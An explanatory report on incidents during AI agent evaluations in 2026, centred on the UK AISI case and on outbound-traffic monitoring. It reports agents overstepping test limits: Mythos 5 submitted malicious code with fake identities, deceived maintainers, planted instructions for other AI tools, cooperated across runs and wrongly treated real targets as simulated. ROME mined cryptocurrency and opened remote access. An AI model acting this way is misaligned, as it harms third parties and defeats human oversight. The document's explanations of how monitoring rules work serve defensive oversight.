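# Detecting and containing incidents during AI evaluations

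## What counts as an incident in an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic evaluate their own models and also use specialist firms and government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Early evaluations were mostly scored sets of questions, and even a dangerous answer was only text. Many evaluations now test agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. In 2026, some agents under test acted against real companies and people without the testers' approval. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in training or testing that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half involved actions that reached an outside party. The count comes from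 a vendor and is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to work through a task in many steps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) describes agent systems as capable of autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Testers run the same task many times because the same agent may approach it differently each time. They keep a transcript of each run, which contains the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment set up for the test.

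In a simple cyber test, the tester sets up two machines on a private network. The agent gets a command line on one, and the other hosts a small web application with a deliberate flaw. Exploiting the flaw gives access to a file containing a random string, the "flag", which the tester tells the agent to find and submit. The agent inspects the second machine and tries one approach after another, reading the errors as it goes, until it submits the right string or runs out of time, perhaps after a few hundred steps. Security professionals have long trained on such exercises, which they call capture-the-flag. Hostile-looking activity is normal in this test because the tester has told the agent to attack a computer. The score depends only on the string, so an agent can also earn full marks by a route that nobody had in mind.

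The sandbox keeps such a route from affecting anyone else. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a classification from March 2026 that divides a sandbox into seven layers. They cover the separation of the agent's program from the host computer, its use of computing resources, the files it can touch, the network it can reach, the credentials it can see, the operations it may perform, and the record of what it did. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4, where 1 means the program inside can ignore the restriction and 4 means the restriction is part of the sandbox's structure. In the flag test, the network layer matters most. If a test needs some outside connection, the operator can limit it with an allow-list, which names the destinations a machine may contact, and a gateway, a controlled point that passes the permitted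 traffic and records it.

Testers also remove protections on purpose. Commercial models usually come with safeguards such as a cyber classifier, a filter that blocks dangerous hacking requests or outputs. Testers turn it off because it may lower the model's score, and they want to measure the most the model can do, since a determined attacker may find a way round the filter. They also allow internet access, because human hackers look things up and download tools, and a model without a connection may score below its real ability. The conditions that measure capability best therefore also leave the public least protected from a capable agent. AISI turned off the classifier and allowed internet access in its July 2026 tests. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts that agents in those tests took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs.

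### Escape, misuse of access, misconfiguration

The incidents of 2026 fall into three kinds, and the differences decide what a defender could have seen.

A sandbox escape occurs when an agent gets past a boundary that the operator built and intended to hold. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models left an isolated internal evaluation and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions from the intrusion, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, and the campaign involved four accounts at four outside services.

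An agent can misuse access it was given without breaking through any barrier. AISI had given its agents access to the open internet. Using only connections that the set-up allowed, one of them tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It used false identities to press the project's maintainer until the maintainer refused.

A misconfigured test is a different case, because the operator is wrong about how the sandbox is set up. Irregular, a firm that runs cyber evaluations for AI developers, had a test environment that could reach the public internet, although the instructions told the model that it could not. The target's made-up name happened to match a real domain, and an OpenAI model attacked the real site. Anthropic found three cases of its own models reaching real systems from third-party test environments. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had publicly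 disclosed to one fault in one evaluation scenario.

SC Media's columnist insists that escapes, misused access and misconfigured tests are technically different failures and should not be treated as one. For detection, that is right. An escape has to cross a boundary and may leave a trace there. Misused access looks like permitted traffic until someone checks its purpose. In a misconfigured test, nobody may be monitoring the outside connection, because everyone involved thinks there isn't one. Escape and misconfiguration can overlap, though. Coder's chief executive argues that the Hugging Face incident would have gone very differently if the sandbox had been properly configured. Coder has a commercial interest in saying so, but an agent that gets through a weak boundary has still escaped, even though the operator is also at fault for the way the boundary was built.

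### The ordinary cycle of incident response

Organisations have had a routine for handling computer break-ins for decades, and most of its vocabulary carries over to AI evaluations. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's guidance back to a 1991 publication. The current series, Special Publication 800-61, began in 2004, and its 2012 revision set out the routine as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity.

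Suppose someone uses a clerk's password to log in to a company's payroll system at three in the morning, from a country where the company has no staff. Preparation means the system keeps logs and the night shift knows whom to call. Detection is the alert, an automatic notice that something in the logs breaks a rule or departs from the usual pattern. In analysis, also called triage, a responder works out whether this is a thief or the clerk on holiday, how serious it is and who must act. Containment stops the intrusion from continuing or spreading. The responder disables the account and isolates the affected machine, cutting it off from other systems while preserving its evidence. Eradication removes whatever the thief left behind and closes the way in. Recovery returns clean systems to service. Afterwards the team records what it learned and uses it to prepare for the next incident.

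NIST (2025) issued the third revision of its incident response guidance on 3 April 2025 and changed the incident response cycle. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) says that in 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two, but that they are now frequent and recovery can take weeks or months. The revision therefore spreads the work over the six "Functions" of NIST's general cybersecurity framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which is part of running the whole organisation. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Improvement, a category within Identify, collects lessons from all six Functions at any time, rather than only at the end, and feeds them back. The revision also no longer gives detailed instructions,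 on the grounds that techniques change too fast and vary too much for one fixed document.

Under the US Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), an occurrence is an incident if it actually or imminently jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It is also an incident if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

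### An intruder that the operator started

All seven examples of incidents in the 2025 revision begin with an attacker, but in an evaluation the operator starts the program, gives it valid credentials and, in a cyber test, tells it to hack. The words "without lawful authority" hardly apply on the operator's own machines, because the agent has permission to be there. The part of the definition about policies would also cover an agent that broke a written rule of the test, but organisations mostly write acceptable use policies for people, and the limits of an evaluation task are often not written down. The definition is easier to apply to Hugging Face, the outside company, because someone got into its systems without permission, which is an incident under any definition. The operator has the harder task of recognising an incident in the behaviour of a program it is running on purpose.

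In January 2026, NIST requested views on the security of AI agents, and by March it had received more than 80 substantive comments. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a think-tank summary of the comments, Wallsten and Lam (2026) report that Anthropic and Microsoft both said FISMA and SP 800-61 do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. They list this among the calls for updated definitions of an incident. But they also list Microsoft among the many commenters who wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a comment from the Foundation for American Innovation, states that an agent's behaviour can diverge from its authorised purpose even when its credentials are valid and its permissions were legitimately granted.

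The steps of the incident response cycle, like the definitions, fit AI evaluations poorly. Detection rules for ordinary intrusions look for scanning, odd logins and attempts to exploit flaws, but in the flag test the tester allows the agent to do all of these. The target address may be the only visible difference between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. Containment is also difficult. At a NIST workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, attended by more than 400 people, participants warned that isolating a single machine may not stop an agent that can reach several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also said that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators cannot count on reproducing what happened. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns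 that an organisation that cannot see why a system acted, or how far the effects go, may suspend far more than it needs to.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes NIST's report on the workshop as concluding that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. "Incomplete" seems the better word, because the old cycle lacks a description of what to look for, but its steps still apply. An operator whose agent is attacking a third party still has to notice the attack, stop it, keep the evidence, find out how far it got and fix the cause, in much the same order as before.

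The workshop paper *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories of incident. AI is the object when somebody attacks it, steals it or poisons its data, and the subject when its use or malfunction causes harm. This correctly places the evaluation cases under malfunction, but counts them only if they cause harm. AISI's investigators found no harm from the July episode, so it might not have counted as an incident.

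### The control incident

Under the guidance that NIST published on 16 October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), an incident need not cause harm. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It uses "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "AI" because a recent executive order requires the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* both report its definition of the central term, "SI control incident". Such an incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or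 security measures that the operator imposed to define the intended scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent's action. If an agent obeys commands that an outsider hid in a web page (a prompt injection), the guidance treats the action as instructed, so the event falls outside the definition. The same applies to a model with a deliberately built backdoor. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. National Law Review distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from conventional incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target, but one event can be both.

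A sandbox escape fits easily. The sandbox is an explicit control, and nobody told OpenAI's models to leave it.

Misuse of granted access can count as an incident even if the limits on that access were only "implicit". AISI's agents broke through no technical barriers, so a definition confined to such barriers would have missed them. But no sensible reading of a cybersecurity exercise includes deceiving a volunteer who maintains somebody else's software, and the guidance lists unauthorised communications with external parties among its examples. The drawback is that operators will have to argue, after the event, about limits they never wrote down. Operators who state the scope of each task beforehand will find it much easier to show what counts as misuse.

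Misconfigured tests are hard to classify. Irregular's environment specified a target by name, and the model attacked the real site with that name. On a strict reading, this was an instructed action, because the operator's mistake turned a legitimate order into an attack on a stranger and the agent never departed from its mandate, which is how National Law Review frames the question. But the operator meant the exercise to stay inside the simulation, and the guidance's examples include exploiting a weakness that human error introduced. The classification probably has to depend on what the agent did with the connection. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model solved a capture-the-flag challenge by publishing a malicious package in a public software registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it. If the task had not made the registry a target, this looks much more like a control incident, even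 though, by TechRadar's account, the instructions had told Anthropic's models that they were in an offline simulation. The definition depends on who directed the action, and an agent's mistaken belief about its environment does not make the action instructed. A misconfigured test in which the agent never used the open connection would be a near-miss.

Mitiga's co-founder objects to the exclusion of prompt injection, which means the definition doesn't cover a company affected by an agent's actions if an adversary caused them. The definition is also hard for operators to apply because it depends on the cause of an action, which they usually don't know when an alert arrives, and they have to stop the run before finding out. An agent sending data to an unfamiliar address may be following a command it read on a web page, pursuing its task in a way it devised itself, or attacking an assigned target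 whose name turns out to be real.

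## How did the UK AI Security Institute detect and contain its July 2026 incident?

AISI faced this decision on the morning of 28 July 2026, after its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test machines through Tor, an anonymity network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines, but its agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. Most of what outsiders know comes from AISI's own *Incident Report*, which it published on 4 August alongside a 35-page technical report. AISI is fairly frank about its failure, and Anthropic, whose model took most of the unsanctioned actions, has since analysed that model's transcripts as well.

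### A test with an open connection

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network for attack exercises, with a new one. Each agent had to solve a capture-the-flag challenge on a range. Seven models made 122 runs across the two ranges. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 43, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 35, and five other models made the other 44.

Each agent worked inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which kept it isolated from AISI's other systems throughout the incident. But AISI had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the technical report acknowledges that AISI never explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

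Willison (2026), a software developer, was most surprised that AISI ran these agents without any network sandboxing. Given that and the disabled classifiers, he was not at all surprised that they attacked real targets. He is right about the network, although open access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the agents it had told to attack computers had the loosest network rules.

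### From the alert to isolation

The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and quickly found that the agent had opened a malicious pull request (a proposed code change) on a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI treated this as a security incident, halted every related evaluation and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. Within one hour of the alert, it had terminated all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all the runs using automated transcript scans and manual analysis by experts.

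AISI stopped the whole experiment after finding one pull request from one run. It did not yet know that nine other runs also contained unsanctioned actions, or whether the agent had believed its targets were part of the exercise. Ending only that run would have preserved the rest of the experiment, but any other misbehaving agent would have kept its open connection. AISI also disabled access to the models, which kept colleagues from causing the same problem in another test.

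Taking the test machines offline did not remove the accounts, messages and code the agents had left on GitHub, so AISI had to work with GitHub to delete them.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The review found 19 distinct unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI considers four kinds of behaviour the most significant: an attack on an open-source project, direct attempts to deceive people, instructions planted for other AI systems, and cooperation between agents in separate runs.

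A Mythos 5 agent carried out most of the actions in one sustained effort. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reproduces AISI's 34.5-hour timeline of this case. The agent first tried and failed to solve the challenge by permitted means. It then searched GitHub and chose a project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and used several invented identities to press the maintainers to accept the change. An outside developer examined the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent denied this and used a second account to vouch for the code. The maintainers never approved it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the agent kept trying until it reached its token limit, the cap on how much text a run may process.

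In the same effort, the agent contacted people and sent them files, some of which were harmful. It also tried to place instructions where other people's AI coding tools might read and follow them. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and material it left behind.

Anthropic examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs that contained unsanctioned actions. According to XenoSpectrum, in one case the model published a fake payment page to distribute malware, and in another it tried to log in to a real developer's account. In six of the eight, it repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. These attempts are hard to reconcile with AISI's statement that no agent attacked its systems, unless AISI does not count the machine the agent was working on.

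The investigation found no real-world harm, but some of the agent's actions had a limited effect. A member of the public who was suspicious of the malicious code ran it in an isolated environment. AISI's diagram, as transcribed by Willison, shows that the agent briefly had access to that environment. If the person had run the code on an ordinary computer, the agent would have had access to that computer instead.

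### Rates per run

AISI and Anthropic's counts give the following rates.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The share of runs is a better measure than the number of actions, because one long run accounts for so many of the actions. But the samples are small. If every run were independent, nine cases in 43 would be compatible with an underlying rate of about 11% to 35%, and one case in 35 with a rate of about 0.5% to 15%. The five other models together had no cases in 44 runs, which would be compatible with a rate of up to about 8%. The runs were also not fully independent. Some agents picked up accounts and material that an earlier agent had left, so one agent's misbehaviour may have made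 another's more likely.

These rates cannot be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Commercial models usually run with the filters that AISI had turned off, and few users ask a model to break into a network and then leave it to work alone for a day or more. The challenge was also difficult, and some runs had faulty instructions. Each of these conditions probably raised the rate, but the experiment did not vary them one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. Given these rates, though, an evaluator who repeats a test of this kind dozens of times with a similar model should plan for the behaviour to occur.

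### Three days to notice

Time to detection is the interval between the first unsanctioned action and the operator's recognition of it. In this incident it was roughly two and a half to three and a half days, depending on when on 25 July the first action took place. That is more than fifty times as long as AISI needed to contain the agents.

General security monitoring raised the alert after the fact. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation as it ran, though it says that doing so could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The transcripts contained plenty of evidence. In the worst run, according to AISI's summary, the agent's reasoning included a plan to time a post from its second account so that the endorsement would look independent. Anyone reading that at the time would have recognised that the agent was trying to deceive someone outside the test, or would at least have asked who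 the other party was.

The detection also depended partly on luck. The agent used Tor to get past some of GitHub's restrictions, and that traffic triggered the alert. An agent that did not need Tor would not have triggered it. AISI apparently found the other nine runs by reviewing transcripts, so the monitoring led it directly to only one of the ten runs.

According to XenoSpectrum, the agent was already using Tor when it created its GitHub account, before it submitted any code. If so, an alert at that point, followed by a response as fast as the actual one, might have ended the run before any maintainer received the malicious proposal.

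People outside the test had to protect themselves. The pull request was already public when AISI began its review. The run that produced it seems to have ended on its own when it reached its token limit. If so, the one-hour containment cut short other agents' work but did not stop the most serious attack. That attack failed because an outside developer read the code carefully and the maintainers rejected the pull request. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

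Anthropic has said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Those systems were not monitoring AISI's runs, so the incident did not test whether they would have.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work, after tightening its controls on internet access, introducing real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests. The pause was part of the harm the incident caused, since it interrupted AISI's work of finding dangerous capabilities before the public gets access to a model.

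Real-time monitoring matters more as runs get longer. In tests AISI reported in December, again with the models' safeguards disabled, the median run took 15.4 hours with one OpenAI model and 42.6 hours with another, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Runs that long can continue overnight, so a team that learns of a problem the next morning may again find that the attack is already over.

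### Why the agents went outside the test

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents searched persistently for ways to solve a difficult challenge, and some of the ways they found involved deceiving real people, which nobody had instructed them to do.

Faults in the task made this worse. In some runs, the instructions prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution, so an agent could not solve the challenge as designed without breaking a rule. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 received such instructions in 10 runs and tried the forbidden route in seven of them. These are not the same 10 runs as those with unsanctioned actions on the internet. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, which is plausible, but it concedes that this is only part of the explanation. Some agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to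 solve the task properly.

AISI also mentions that it had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) or to limit what they did online. Such instructions had not seemed necessary for models that developers had trained to behave well. An explicit rule would have taken little effort to add and would have made the limits of the test clearer. The agents might not have obeyed it, since in most of the Mythos 5 runs with a forbidden network, the model tried to use the network anyway. But obeying in those runs meant failing the task, whereas a correctly designed challenge would have remained solvable under a ban on contacting strangers. The seven cases therefore do not prove that such a ban would have failed.

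The agents could reach outside parties because AISI had left internet access open. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as capabilities advanced. An operator has far more control over internet access than over an agent's persistence. Restricting access can also limit the consequences of mistakes in the task, which will probably keep happening. AISI promised extra checks on its tasks after July, but the range in its December report also had a network misconfiguration. Help Net Security says this gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

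### Did the agent treat its targets as real?

The evidence was mixed, and in August AISI could not say when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world, or how far it believed they were part of a fictional exercise. In the most serious case, the agent appeared to believe, wrongly, that the GitHub project was connected to its task. An agent that attacks a stranger because it mistakes a real project for a simulated one makes a different error from one that knows the project is real.

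AISI returned to the question in experiments published on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, placed Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the original evaluation. They gave it a summary of what it had supposedly done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing the attack would be harmful. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In many cases it attacked even though it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

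The researchers also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the evaluation. According to The Indian Express, this did not reduce the rate of attacks. That is evidence against simple confusion as the cause, although it comes from simulations, and a model may behave differently when a real person is involved. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A reviewer who believed the agent's written claim that no real person was involved might have dismissed the alert.

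Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day. It replayed the original run from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83% is compatible with the 20.9% in AISI's evaluation because each replay began well into a run that had already gone wrong, whereas AISI's figure covers whole runs from the start. The comparison between models is more useful because it suggests that the situation alone did not produce the attack.

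AISI and Anthropic agree that newer models showed much less of this behaviour in their comparisons, but disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were more cautious because they recognised a test. Newer models are not always safer in this respect. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In that test, other language models simulated the whole environment, so the agent could not reach anyone outside it.

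AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident. As of late October, the review had not yet taken place. Outside reviewers could establish when the Tor traffic began and whether AISI had other signs of trouble before the morning of 28 July.

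## How does monitoring outbound traffic reveal misbehaviour?

An agent in a sandbox acts on the outside world by sending data over a network, so a record of what leaves the test machine can show that a run has gone beyond its limits. AISI got its first warning from such a record in July 2026, when a test machine used Tor. Security teams have monitored outbound traffic for decades to find infected computers and stolen data, and evaluators can use the same tools. How well they work depends largely on how much internet access the operator allows.

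### What a connection leaves on record

Suppose an agent runs a command to download a scanning tool from a public website. The test machine first sends the site's name to a name server to get the site's numerical address. The name server can log this lookup, called a DNS query, recording which machine sent it, the name requested and the time. The machine then connects to the address, and a firewall on the route can keep a flow record, a one-line summary of the connection. The record contains the source and destination addresses, a port number that usually indicates the type of service, the start and end times, and the number of bytes sent each way. For example, a flow record might show that machine 417 connected to an address in Germany at 03:12:08, sent 4 kilobytes, received 38 megabytes and disconnected six seconds later. This looks like a download because the machine received far more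 data than it sent; the reverse would look like an upload.

If all traffic has to pass through a gateway, the gateway can log which run made each request, which credential it presented, and whether the request was allowed or refused. Records of refused requests are worth keeping because somebody should probably look at a run in which an agent tries forty forbidden addresses in a minute, even if it reaches none of them.

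Most web traffic is now encrypted, which hides the contents of a message or file and the exact page that a machine requested. The flow record stays visible because the network needs the addresses to deliver the data. The site's name is usually readable too, both in the lookup and in the opening message of the connection, although newer protocols can encrypt both. Someone watching the network can therefore see that a test machine sent 6 kilobytes to GitHub, but not whether it sent a search query, a bug report or a malicious pull request. Tor also hides the final destination by passing traffic through a chain of relays, of which only the first is visible from the test machine's side, so AISI could not tell from the Tor alert alone what the agent was doing.

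An operator can read encrypted traffic from its own machines if the gateway decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again before passing it on. The test machine has to trust the gateway's certificate. Companies hesitate to do this to their staff, who may be using a bank's or doctor's website, but that privacy concern doesn't apply to a test machine. Some programs won't connect through such a gateway, and the resulting logs may contain working passwords, so the operator has to guard them.

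### Rules that turn records into alerts

The simplest detection rule raises an alert when a machine contacts a destination that is not on its allow-list. The rule needs no description of an attack, so it also works against new ones. It could have exposed the fault at Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the model's instructions included the internal addresses of its simulated target. Irregular therefore had a list of legitimate targets, and the first connection to the real company's site would have fallen outside it. Most false alarms come from ordinary software. A package may fetch parts from a site the operator did not think to list, and large websites use many addresses that change from week to week.

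An allow-list rule can also reveal the operator's own mistakes. *Log2NS* (2021), a study of firewall logs, grouped similar connections and found one group going to a region that the network was not supposed to contact. The firewall's configuration showed that a single rule, labelled as a bypass, was letting the traffic through, and that no attack was involved. In a misconfigured evaluation, similar analysis could reveal the mistake before any agent used the connection.

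Another rule compares destinations with a list of known anonymity services. Tor publishes the addresses of most of its relays, which makes the comparison easy. Few evaluation tasks require Tor, so an alert usually deserves immediate attention. The alert can still be false if the task involves looking for leaked data on Tor, or if a relay's owner also runs an ordinary website at the same address. The rule also catches only agents that use a listed service, which is a greater weakness than the false alerts.

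Volume rules flag a machine that sends far more data than usual for its task. They catch bulk copying, but they misfire when an agent uploads a large, legitimate file or works for longer than the others. Evaluators also have to consider which way the data moves. Office rules flag large outbound transfers because that is how stolen files leave a company. An agent that attacks an outside company sends short commands and receives the stolen data, so its traffic may look like a harmless download. Irregular notes that most security systems protect an organisation from threats, and few tools protect third parties from an automated attacker inside it.

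Repeated contact at fixed intervals is suspicious because malicious software often contacts its controller this way to get new instructions. A rule can flag a machine that contacts the same unfamiliar address every minute for hours. This may reveal a program that an agent has installed and left running, such as a cryptocurrency miner. But harmless activity can also produce regular contact, such as clock synchronisation, software update checks, or an agent reloading the same page all night while it waits for a reply.

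Name lookups need their own rule because a machine can often make them even when the operator has blocked all other traffic. The rule flags very long or random-looking names, sudden bursts of lookups, and queries to outside name servers. *Log2NS* describes finding machines that queried public name servers on the internet, and adding firewall rules to make them use the local one. False alarms are common here too, because some web services normally generate long, random-looking names, and an agent exploring a simulated network may try hundreds of names in a few minutes.

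On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got limited access to the internet through a misconfigured lookup service, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). OpenAI then restricted lookups to approved domains and record types. This allow-list also simplifies the detection rule, because the operator no longer has to decide which names look odd. OpenAI's monitoring system, which examines models' reasoning and tool use, had flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

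The last common rule applies when each run has its own credential. Only one machine should ever present that credential, so its appearance anywhere else suggests that someone has copied it. Innocent causes include a cloud machine that restarts with a new address and an engineer who borrows a run's credential to fix a fault. A broader version of the rule flags any unusual use of a credential or account. An alert of this kind started the investigation that led OpenAI to discover its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 19 July a security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests associated with an internal service that supplied software packages to agents.

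The credential rule requires each workload to have its own credential, but OpenAI had given many workloads the same one for its package service. The rule also does not help with other people's credentials. The agents used Hugging Face users' credentials that they had found exposed on the internet. OpenAI had no record of where those users normally logged in from, so only Hugging Face could have noticed the misuse.

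### The ROME case

A network alert also exposed an agent's misbehaviour during the training of ROME, a model for multi-step software tasks. *Let It Flow* (December 2025), which introduced the model, reports that the first signal came from Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall. Early one morning, the firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

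The team first treated the violations as an ordinary security incident and suspected either an outside intruder or a mistake in the outbound controls. But the violations recurred at no particular time across several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself. None of the task instructions called for it. In the most serious instance, the agent opened a remote-access channel to an address outside the company's cloud. It had also used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

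The comparison of timestamps is the most useful part of this account. A firewall record gives a time and a machine, and the agent's log gives a time and a command, so comparing them can link a connection to the agent's decision. Matching times alone could be a coincidence, or the result of a malicious package that the agent installed without knowing its contents, but the logged commands make both explanations much less likely. The paper describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, which is plausible but is the developers' interpretation. It gives no dates or number of runs, so readers can't tell how long the behaviour went on before the firewall detected it.

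ROME was in training and AISI's agents were under evaluation, but in both cases the first alert came from general security equipment unrelated to AI. The agents' behaviour was also easy for such equipment to detect, since network defenders have long watched for cryptocurrency mining and Tor use.

### How many alerts are false?

Unsanctioned behaviour is rare in most evaluations, so even a good rule can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, agents misbehave in 10 of 10,000 runs. A broad rule that catches 90% of the misbehaving runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve is real. A narrow rule that catches 10% of the misbehaving runs and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others produces one true alert and about one false one.

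An alert from the narrow rule is much more likely to be real, but on its own the rule would miss nine of the ten misbehaving agents. The broad rule catches nearly all of them, but with far more false alarms than real detections. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each alert, 109 alerts take about 27 hours. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a full set of evaluations.

A team can use both rules if it attaches different responses to them. An alert from the narrow rule can stop the run automatically, though this will wrongly stop about one harmless run in 10,000. An alert from the broad rule should go to a second check. Suppose that check forwards 90% of the true alerts and only 5% of the false ones. The team then has about 8 true alerts and 5 false ones to examine, which it can do the same morning. The second check will probably do less well than this, because it may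 make the same mistakes as the first. For example, almost any monitor would flag an agent for downloading a legitimate hacking tool.

Stopping every run that the broad rule flags could prevent an attack on a stranger, but the operator would lose about 1% of its runs, mostly those in which agents used the network heavily. These may include the most skilful attempts, so removing them could make the model appear less capable than it is. The operator could instead pause flagged runs until a person has looked at them, which avoids most of this problem if the reviewers are quick.

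A rule's value also depends on how often agents misbehave. Irregular reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, whereas 10 of AISI's 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions. The table applies the same two invented rules to these rates.

| Misbehaving runs | Broad rule: true alerts | Broad rule: false alerts | Narrow rule: true alerts | Narrow rule: false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
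| 10 in 10,000 (invented) | 9 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 (Irregular's upper limit) | 0.9 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 in 122 (AISI, July 2026) | 9 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Nearly nine in ten of the broad rule's alerts would have been real at AISI, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at Irregular. An operator therefore cannot adopt another's rules and expect the same share of real alerts, even if the rules are equally accurate in both places.

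The narrow rule's false-alarm rate is realistic for ordinary malware. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) tested a system that automatically writes detection rules from captured traffic, and measured a false-positive rate of 0.0072% on harmless traffic. The same rules would probably do worse in a cyber evaluation, where the harmless traffic is full of scans and attempted break-ins. Even a low rate per connection can produce many false alarms across runs. If a rule wrongly flags 0.0072% of connections, a run with 1,000 innocent connections has about a 7% chance of at least one false alarm, so about 700 of every 10,000 such runs would have one.

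### Easier and harder than an office

In some respects, a test machine is easier to monitor than an employee's laptop. It often exists for only a few hours or days, starts from a known set of software, and isn't used for personal browsing. Its operator knows the task, and so can list in advance what the machine should need to contact. Hundreds of other machines may be doing the same task at the same time, which makes one that behaves differently easy to spot.

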